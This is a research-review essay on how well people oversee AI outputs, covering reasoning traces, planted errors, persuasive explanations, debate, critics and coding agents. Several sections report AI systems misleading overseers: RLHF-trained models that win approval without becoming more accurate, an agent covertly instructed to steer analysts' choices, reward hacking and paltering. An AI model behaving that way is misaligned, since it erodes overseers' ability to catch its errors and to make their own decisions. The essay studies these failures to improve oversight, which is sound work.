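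Each person judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. People earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the full trace, a summary of it, a rationale arguing that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries, rationales and arguments.

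The table shows how often people accepted the answers, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

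In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but about the same share of wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people who saw arguments for and against the answer, and both groups made the correct judgment 60.4% of the time. These results don't support the abstract's claims that traces, like one-sided rationales, make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference.

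A second set of figures in the paper gives nearly the same result. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is:

recall × (1/precision − 1)

Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. The formula gives 53% for people who saw only the answer and 55% for people who also saw the trace, so any harm from the trace was small. The one-sided rationale fits the abstract better because it raised acceptance of both wrong and right answers, though it raised acceptance of right ones much more.

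Part of the confusion comes from what the paper calls false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% for people who also saw an explanation. All four kinds of explanation lowered it, although the paper describes traces and rationales as raising it. False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so it would be much lower with a more accurate model even if people were no better at catching errors.

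Arguments for and against may still be better for an overseer who mainly needs to catch errors. People who saw them accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were correct. People who saw the full trace accepted 64.5%.

However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven fewer acceptances, and its margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way. The increase in accepted right answers among people with traces is less likely to be due to chance, but the paper's results section reports no significance tests for either change. The arguments against an answer could also be weak. Those against one correct answer were mostly a list of mistakes someone might make on such a problem, whereas an opponent in a debate would attack the actual solution.

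Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales and 56.5% of the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the rationales after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, and it was told to explain why the answer was correct. As with zippers, people's feeling of understanding was a poor guide to what they had learned.

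People missed more errors when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the others. The paper's figures imply that they caught about 16% of the errors when they found the trace helpful and 78% when they didn't. They also rejected about 11% of right answers when they found the trace helpful and 47% when they didn't. Much of the difference was therefore a general readiness to accept or reject answers.

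Confusing traces were a weak sign of a wrong answer. About 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. A model may write a trace that is harder to follow when a problem is hard for it. If so, a summary that makes every trace read smoothly could remove a useful clue. The experiment didn't test this. People with summaries had lower sensitivity than people with full traces, but the gap could be due to chance, and the summaries were written by GPT-4o-mini, an older small model.

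### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted particular mistakes in the reasoning traces to find out which ones readers notice. The previous experiment had no planted mistakes, only whole answers that were right or wrong. Park and Deng's team recruited 800 people online and showed each person one picture with a short description of a situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and the AI's verdict on whether the behavior in the situation was morally acceptable.

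The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors and left some of it unchanged. In the rest, they removed an important step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail not in the picture or description. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

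| Planted error | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row gives the false-alarm rate. Measured against that rate, people were about half as sensitive to missing steps (d′ of 0.75) as to contradictions (1.51) or invented details (1.44). Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements, but to notice a missing step, they have to think of something that isn't on the page. Some participants may also have noticed a gap but thought the missing step too obvious to state, or not considered the gap a "factual or logical error".

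Missing steps were also the most common problem in model reasoning with no planted errors. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine such reasoning from six models, and it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of its judgments.

AI checkers had the same weakness as people, but their instructions made a large difference. They caught 31% of missing steps when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the instructions named the types of error, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. When asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the error-free reasoning. A list of error types might also help human overseers, although the study didn't test this.

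Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system were closely related, with a correlation of 0.82. People who missed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as the 3.23 for reasoning without errors. Those who noticed the error gave 1.99. Park and colleagues accept that these results don't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive to errors. Participants answered the question about errors first, so noticing an error could have lowered their agreement.

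The experiment also varied the tone of the reasoning at random. Confident versions used phrases such as "without doubt", while hedged versions used words such as "might" and "possibly". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their trust barely changed with tone, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect.

These percentages appear to include the reasoning without planted errors, because they average about 46%, whereas people reported an average of 58% of the planted errors. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. That could be harmless if models sounded confident only when they were likely to be right, but in this study the tone was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound.

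### Six ways to present the reasoning

A developer can also change how the reasoning is organized. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, looked at GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, factual research or logic. Each person saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error, and tried to find any faulty step.

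| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of five attempts, chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

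The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, led to more false alarms than plain step-by-step text and made errors harder to find. Perhaps readers checked that the solution followed the plan and paid less attention to the calculations.

The difference in popularity is only two people, since 26% is 13 people and 22% is 11. The difference in false alarms could easily be chance. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so 19.2% must mean 5 false alarms in 26 judgments, and 7.7% probably means 2 in 26. The evidence on finding errors is stronger, because the percentages correspond to 21 out of 22 for plain text and probably 12 out of 21 for the plan.

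Even 95.5% probably overstates how well plain text would work in practice, because someone who saw the same problem in several formats could notice that one contained a different number, while an overseer usually gets only one version. The figures for finding errors also come from different mixtures of problems, because only two of the six formats, the one with smaller questions and the one with a template, had errors planted in factual problems.

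People's preferences weren't always misleading. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 of the 50 participants chose plain step-by-step text, more than chose any other format. A company that wants to know what helps its overseers would therefore do better to ask them which format makes errors easiest to detect than which they prefer overall, and better still to measure how well they detect errors with each.

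The planted errors were all wrong calculations or false premises. None was a missing step, the kind of error Park's participants missed most often, so the study can't show whether any of these formats would help readers notice missing steps.

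## Persuasion and debate: what an opposing argument adds

Park's and Lim's participants looked for errors that researchers had planted. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters judge a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. Because a wrong answer that raters approve earns as much reward as a right one, this training can produce errors that are harder to spot than planted ones.

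Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 64% of its answers overall. To raise that to 74% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 85% of the time. It could get the same increase without becoming more accurate if its explanations persuaded raters to approve 65% of its wrong answers. The approval rate is the same either way, so training favors whichever change is easier to learn.

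### More approval, no more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first direct test of this with human evaluators. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases.

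The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, the researchers trained one model on ratings of arguments about such stories and another on general preferences from a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they used an automatic check that resembled the students' own quick tests. The last column of the table gives the error-catching rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

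| Task and training | Change in approval | Evaluators' mistakes | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, automatic check | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved more of their answers and caught far fewer of their errors. The evaluators were still trying. They used the full three minutes on the stories, as they had before training, and spent slightly longer on the programs. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and evaluators noticed. The arguments were more consistent after training, so evaluators lost the kind of clue that had helped readers in Kim's experiments.

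Later work cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories very short. In about 87% of the examples, the model in training couldn't have worked out the right answer from what remained. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right.

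Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on general preferences with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories short again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from seeing the full story. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the training in the other two setups, although the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

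Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't read everything. That is true of many raters, but a developer would normally let the model see the whole document. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its grader can check an answer than of the usual effects of training on approval. Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk is real.

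*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers got the top rating, but it also made more unverified claims and more often misled people with true statements (paltering).

### Plain, persuasive and false explanations

If training can make explanations more persuasive, it matters how persuasiveness affects their readers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the persuasiveness of explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person's income was above a certain level or whether the person would pass a course. They also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or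 extremely persuasive explanation.

None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase with persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance seemed to drop again with extremely persuasive ones. In an unplanned analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People may therefore have become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which would explain why following a mostly correct AI more often didn't make them more accurate.

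In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended, before and after an AI assistant argued against it. Here too, the assistant changed the most minds with a plain style, using neither a warm tone nor explanations tailored to the person. An overseer watching for flattery and exaggeration could still accept a wrong answer explained in a few plain sentences.

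Those explanations at least supported what the AI had predicted. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written to deceive. The 589 participants rated the truth of 20 news headlines on a five-point scale, saw feedback from an AI and could then change their ratings. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. One group saw only the label "true" or "false", while the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

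Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and honest feedback more often agreed with what people already thought, which may explain the difference.

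Being thoughtful or well informed gave little protection. Danry and colleagues found that a high score on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline when the AI explained why it was "true". However, people believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support the label.

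Argument can also correct false beliefs that earlier arguments encouraged. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a language model discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The model could increase or decrease people's belief in the theories, but later corrections reversed the false beliefs it had encouraged. An overseer who has read a persuasive case for a wrong answer might likewise benefit from hearing the other side.

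### Judging someone else's argument

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people. On their account, people are biased and undemanding when they come up with reasons for their own views, but more critical when they evaluate other people's reasons, especially for conclusions they don't already hold. If so, an overseer may be bad at thinking of objections to an AI's answer but fairly good at judging objections that a second AI provides.

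The theory has limits here. A reader can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, as Danry's participants sometimes did, but can't tell from logic alone that an argument rests on an invented fact. An overseer who has already accepted the AI's answer may also treat the AI's reasons as their own and judge them too leniently.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on fact-checking. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. GPT-3.5 gave a verdict with an explanation, and its verdict was right for about 78% of the claims. Instead of a verdict, one group saw two arguments by the same model, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. The table shows how often people were right when the model's verdict was right and when it was wrong,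 along with the d′ calculated from those two rates.

| Help | Model right | Model wrong | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two arguments made people much more accurate when the model was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Sensitivity hardly changed. People mainly became less inclined to agree with the model, and telling them to be more suspicious might have had the same effect. Passages seemed to improve sensitivity more, but with groups this small, the difference could be chance. People also spent two and a half minutes per claim with passages, compared with one minute with an explanation.

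One of the claims, that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for games won, shows why two arguments may not be enough. He actually ranked fifth. The arguments for and against the claim gave his rank as third and fifth respectively, and both cited Wikipedia, so someone who saw only the arguments could not tell which was right. In their comments, people most often said they had gone with the argument that seemed stronger (42%). In another 27% of the comments, they had noticed that both arguments ended up supporting the same answer. That clue is useful, but it depends on the model arguing badly for the wrong side.

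### One adviser or two debaters

Si's two arguments didn't respond to each other, but in a debate each side can also attack what the other has said. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which one is right. The proposal depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend.

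Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. The debaters argued for two different answers to a question about a science fiction story that they had read and the judge hadn't. They could show the judge short quotes from the story, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also ran both versions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and adviser. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

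| Experts | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference between human debaters and a single human adviser was statistically significant (p = .04), but the researchers began the single-adviser sessions later and with a somewhat different mix of people. Debates were also shorter, and their quotes revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

GPT-4 showed no such gap, partly because it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, so the human results may be a better guide to what a skilled AI adviser could do.

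In 52% of the mistakes with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it. Hiding evidence is harder in a debate, because the opponent has read the same story and can quote it. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 33% the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Requiring one more round in those cases would be an easy fix.

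Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, and again only the debaters could read the story. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The effect can reverse when there is only one adviser. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Persuasive skill seems to do less harm when both sides have it, since the side arguing for the truth can use it too.

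### Judges who already have a view

Overseers often start with a view, unlike people judging questions about an unfamiliar science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were skeptical. They judged each claim before and after hearing either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a single GPT-4o adviser that was wrong about half of the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The figures for right and wrong advisers are calculated from the paper's more detailed results.

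| Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

When a wrong adviser disagreed with people who had been right, about half of them switched to the wrong answer. Debate did much less damage to correct judgments, and people's confidence afterwards matched their accuracy better. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was large for people with mainstream beliefs (15 points) but small and not statistically significant for the skeptics (5 points).

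A single adviser who was right still helped more than a debate did. If people responded to right and wrong advisers as they did here, an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would give them better average accuracy than a debate. Many AI systems are more reliable than that. But people would catch only 37% of such an adviser's errors, so debate could be worth using where missed errors are serious, even if it lowers average accuracy.

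The most recent of these studies found a larger gain from debate, but the evidence for it is weaker. Carro and colleagues had people judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater or adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028) and did not change meaningfully after a session with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). There were only two possible answers, so the debate group had started out worse than guessing, and some of its improvement may just have been a return toward 50%. The debate percentages correspond to 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

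Taking a majority vote among people who had judged a debate independently helped more, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. A company with several reviewers for an important decision may therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to hold a meeting.

### Critiques of a single output

A debate needs two answers, but many overseers have only one output to judge, such as a program or a report. A written critique gives them an opposing argument without requiring a second answer. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

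A critic's false alarms matter most when real bugs are rare. Suppose five out of 100 code changes are faulty, and a critic objects to four of the five but also to 19 of the 95 good ones. Only four of its 23 objections are correct. A reviewer who accepts them all will reject 19 good changes, and one who gets tired of false alarms may start ignoring the critic.

Whether the reviewer can do better than either depends on how easily they can check the objections. If the critic claims that a program crashes when it receives an empty file, the reviewer can test that in seconds. A claim that the program "may not handle unusual input well" gives the reviewer no quick test, so they must either trust the critic or search for the problem alone. Asking a critic for an input that makes the program fail would therefore help more than asking for its general opinion.

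### Claims that neither side can settle

Debate works best under similar conditions. In Michael's experiment, the honest debater could quote a line from the story, and the judge knew the quote was genuine. Torre's ranking would have been just as easy to settle if one of the arguments had included a link to the table of managers. In both cases, the judge only needs to see that one side's claim conflicts with a source both sides accept, and doesn't need to know the subject.

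Without something like that, two good arguments can leave the judge no closer to a decision. If two models disagree about whether a new product will sell well, each can cite plausible market trends, and no fact available today will settle the question. Length can cause the same problem even when there is a right answer. A dishonest debater might rely on a calculation with hundreds of steps, and the opponent might know that it is wrong without being able to show a layperson where. Michael and colleagues warn that some debates could end in a stalemate for this reason. Jain's raters, who seemed to ignore two opposed outputs, may have faced more text than they were willing to compare.

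The debaters also have to know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat answering directly when the debaters had no extra information. Debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognizing right answers. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to make the same mistake, and the judge may take their agreement as confirmation.

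A debate can be useful even when it leaves a judge undecided, as long as the judge says so. In Carro's experiments, people who had seen a debate were right 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, compared with 61% across all their judgments. Uncertain cases could therefore go to an expert or wait for more evidence. But confidence alone isn't a safe filter, since judges in Michael's debates who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

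Debate could also change what models learn in training, since a debater gains nothing from a convincing falsehood if its opponent can expose it. Carro and colleagues mention two early results from 2026 from training AI systems this way. In one, debate led to less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

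## Experts supervising AI agents

A judge in a debate chooses between two known answers to one question, but an expert who gives an AI agent an hour's work gets back a result that depends on many choices, most of which the expert never discussed with it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and six adults. The teacher reads the agent's actions, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website, and has the agent buy the tickets. When the class arrives, it owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

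The agent gave the correct price for the request as the teacher had worded it. The teacher knew where the children lived, but not that it affected the price. An explanation of how the agent found the price would have helped only if it had mentioned that nonresidents pay more.

The expert's decisions also often have no single right answer. Two statisticians can measure a farm's productivity differently without either being wrong, unlike a chatbot that misstates how much vitamin C strawberries contain. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes such decisions while the agent writes the code and does the calculations.

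### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in a randomized trial at Anthropic. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an optional advisory service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The threshold for extending it was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

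The analysts had to make four decisions along the way, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms directly, adjusting for their differences |
| Farms covered | Those that joined | All members |
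| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger farms count more |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). Together, the four choices could therefore put the same service above or below the board's threshold.

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favor. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. An analyst looking for false statements would therefore have found none.

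The analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless of how the coin landed.

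Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed, so the agent did more than supply a preference to analysts who may have had none. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), although a trial with 50 people could easily miss a modest one.

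The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, where its position shifted the analysts' advice by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). But by then the analysts had an estimate, and the agent had influenced most of the choices behind it. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If an expert lets the agent choose the measure and the method, reading its conclusions skeptically comes too late to prevent that influence.

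The trial used one task and an imaginary client, and people may defend their views harder when their own research is at stake. The agent also had instructions to favor one side, whereas an ordinary agent might present some choices neutrally. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan before most participants started, but after 17 had.

Ignoring the agent would not have been a good policy. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Those percentages correspond to six of 11 analyses and three of 50. 新智元 reports that the 11 people who worked without AI had chosen to, so they may have differed from the others in skill. Still, the gap is large and suggests that the same agent can prevent errors while taking over the decisions that have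 no right answer.

### Deference when neither option is wrong

An analyst who measured yield per hectare because the agent favored it made no error, so "overreliance" is the wrong word for what these analysts did. Without wrong answers, researchers can't calculate an error-catching rate or sensitivity. They can still measure deference, which is how far a person's choice follows the agent's, but they have to vary the agent's position at random, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did. In ordinary work, an analyst who agrees with an agent may have reached the same view independently.

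Deferring to an agent can be reasonable. If two options are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by taking the one the agent has ready, and a sound argument is a good reason to change one's mind. The trial can't show whether the analysts found the arguments convincing or just went along with them.

The cooperative's board has more reason to worry, because it thinks it is getting an expert's judgment, but the same expert might have given the opposite advice if a few coins had landed differently. Asking more experts may not help. Suppose the board hires five firms whose analysts all use the same model, and all five recommend expanding the service. The board will probably count five opinions, although the model's preferences may have determined most of the choices in all five analyses. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus, and of AI safety reviews becoming less independent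 for the same reason.

### Reasons borrowed from the agent

When questioned afterwards, the analysts could generally recall what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

People asked why they chose a method usually describe its advantages, not who suggested it, so the 15% doesn't mean that everyone else was hiding the agent's role or had failed to notice it. But their answers would fail the hint test researchers use to judge whether a reasoning trace is faithful.

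Experts can be wrong about other influences on their judgment. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the estate agents as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

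These results weaken the case for making overseers explain their decisions, because an explanation can show that overseers understand a choice without showing that they made it. Explaining how a zipper works can show people that they don't understand it, but the analysts in the trial presumably understood their methods. They could give a good reason for comparing farms over time because the agent had given them one. A manager who read that reason couldn't tell whether the analyst had thought of it before the agent did.

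A test would be harder to pass if it asked for the best case for the rejected option and an estimate of the result that option would have produced. Someone who has heard only the agent's side may have little to say. IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest agents could present the strongest arguments for both options or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first might not stop people from switching, since many analysts in the trial gave up a position they had already taken, but it would at least leave a record of the switch, so a colleague could ask what prompted it.

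### The code looked fine

Many of an agent's choices do have right answers, and overseers can miss a wrong choice even when they make an effort to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, and the code passed the check. Participants had been told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

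In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. The supplied example didn't expose this defect. A participant could find it by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

People readily noticed the blatant defects but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each case.

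| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures came from doing no extra checking. Over half came from generic checks, which could include asking the agent to "check" its own code. Such a request looks like oversight in a log, but it leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong.

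Participants' confidence ratings didn't help identify failures. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Thoroughness ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others.

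The researchers also logged every keystroke, tracked eye movements with smart glasses, and measured heart activity and breathing with a watch. Some eye movements seemed to distinguish fixed defects from missed ones across the whole group, though these differences disappeared or reversed within the same person. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish them, but pauses in typing did. People who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes rather than 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair. Counting clicks and messages may therefore be a poor way for a company to check whether its reviewers are paying attention.

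A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a blatant one, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second group had just six people, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds, an agent that is nearly always right will seldom make the visible mistakes that would keep its overseer alert.

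Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to success rates on other code.

### Showing the choices the agent made

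The generic checks failed because people hadn't thought of what could be wrong, and the teacher at the aquarium had the same problem. Two research groups tried to help by showing which choices an agent had made without being asked to.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at the University of Washington borrowed an idea from statistics called multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many defensible versions of an analysis to see how much the result depends on their choices. The 48 participants stated their beliefs about a question before and after seeing the results of an AI's data analysis. Some saw one analysis with an extreme result, while others saw either three or nine analyses based on different choices.

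Here too there was no right answer, so the researchers measured how far people moved toward the extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who expects an effect of 2%, sees an AI's analysis that finds 10% and settles on 8% has given the AI a weight of 6/8, or 0.75. People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result less weight and ended up closer to the middle of the possible results. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, they rarely proposed their own specific alternative.

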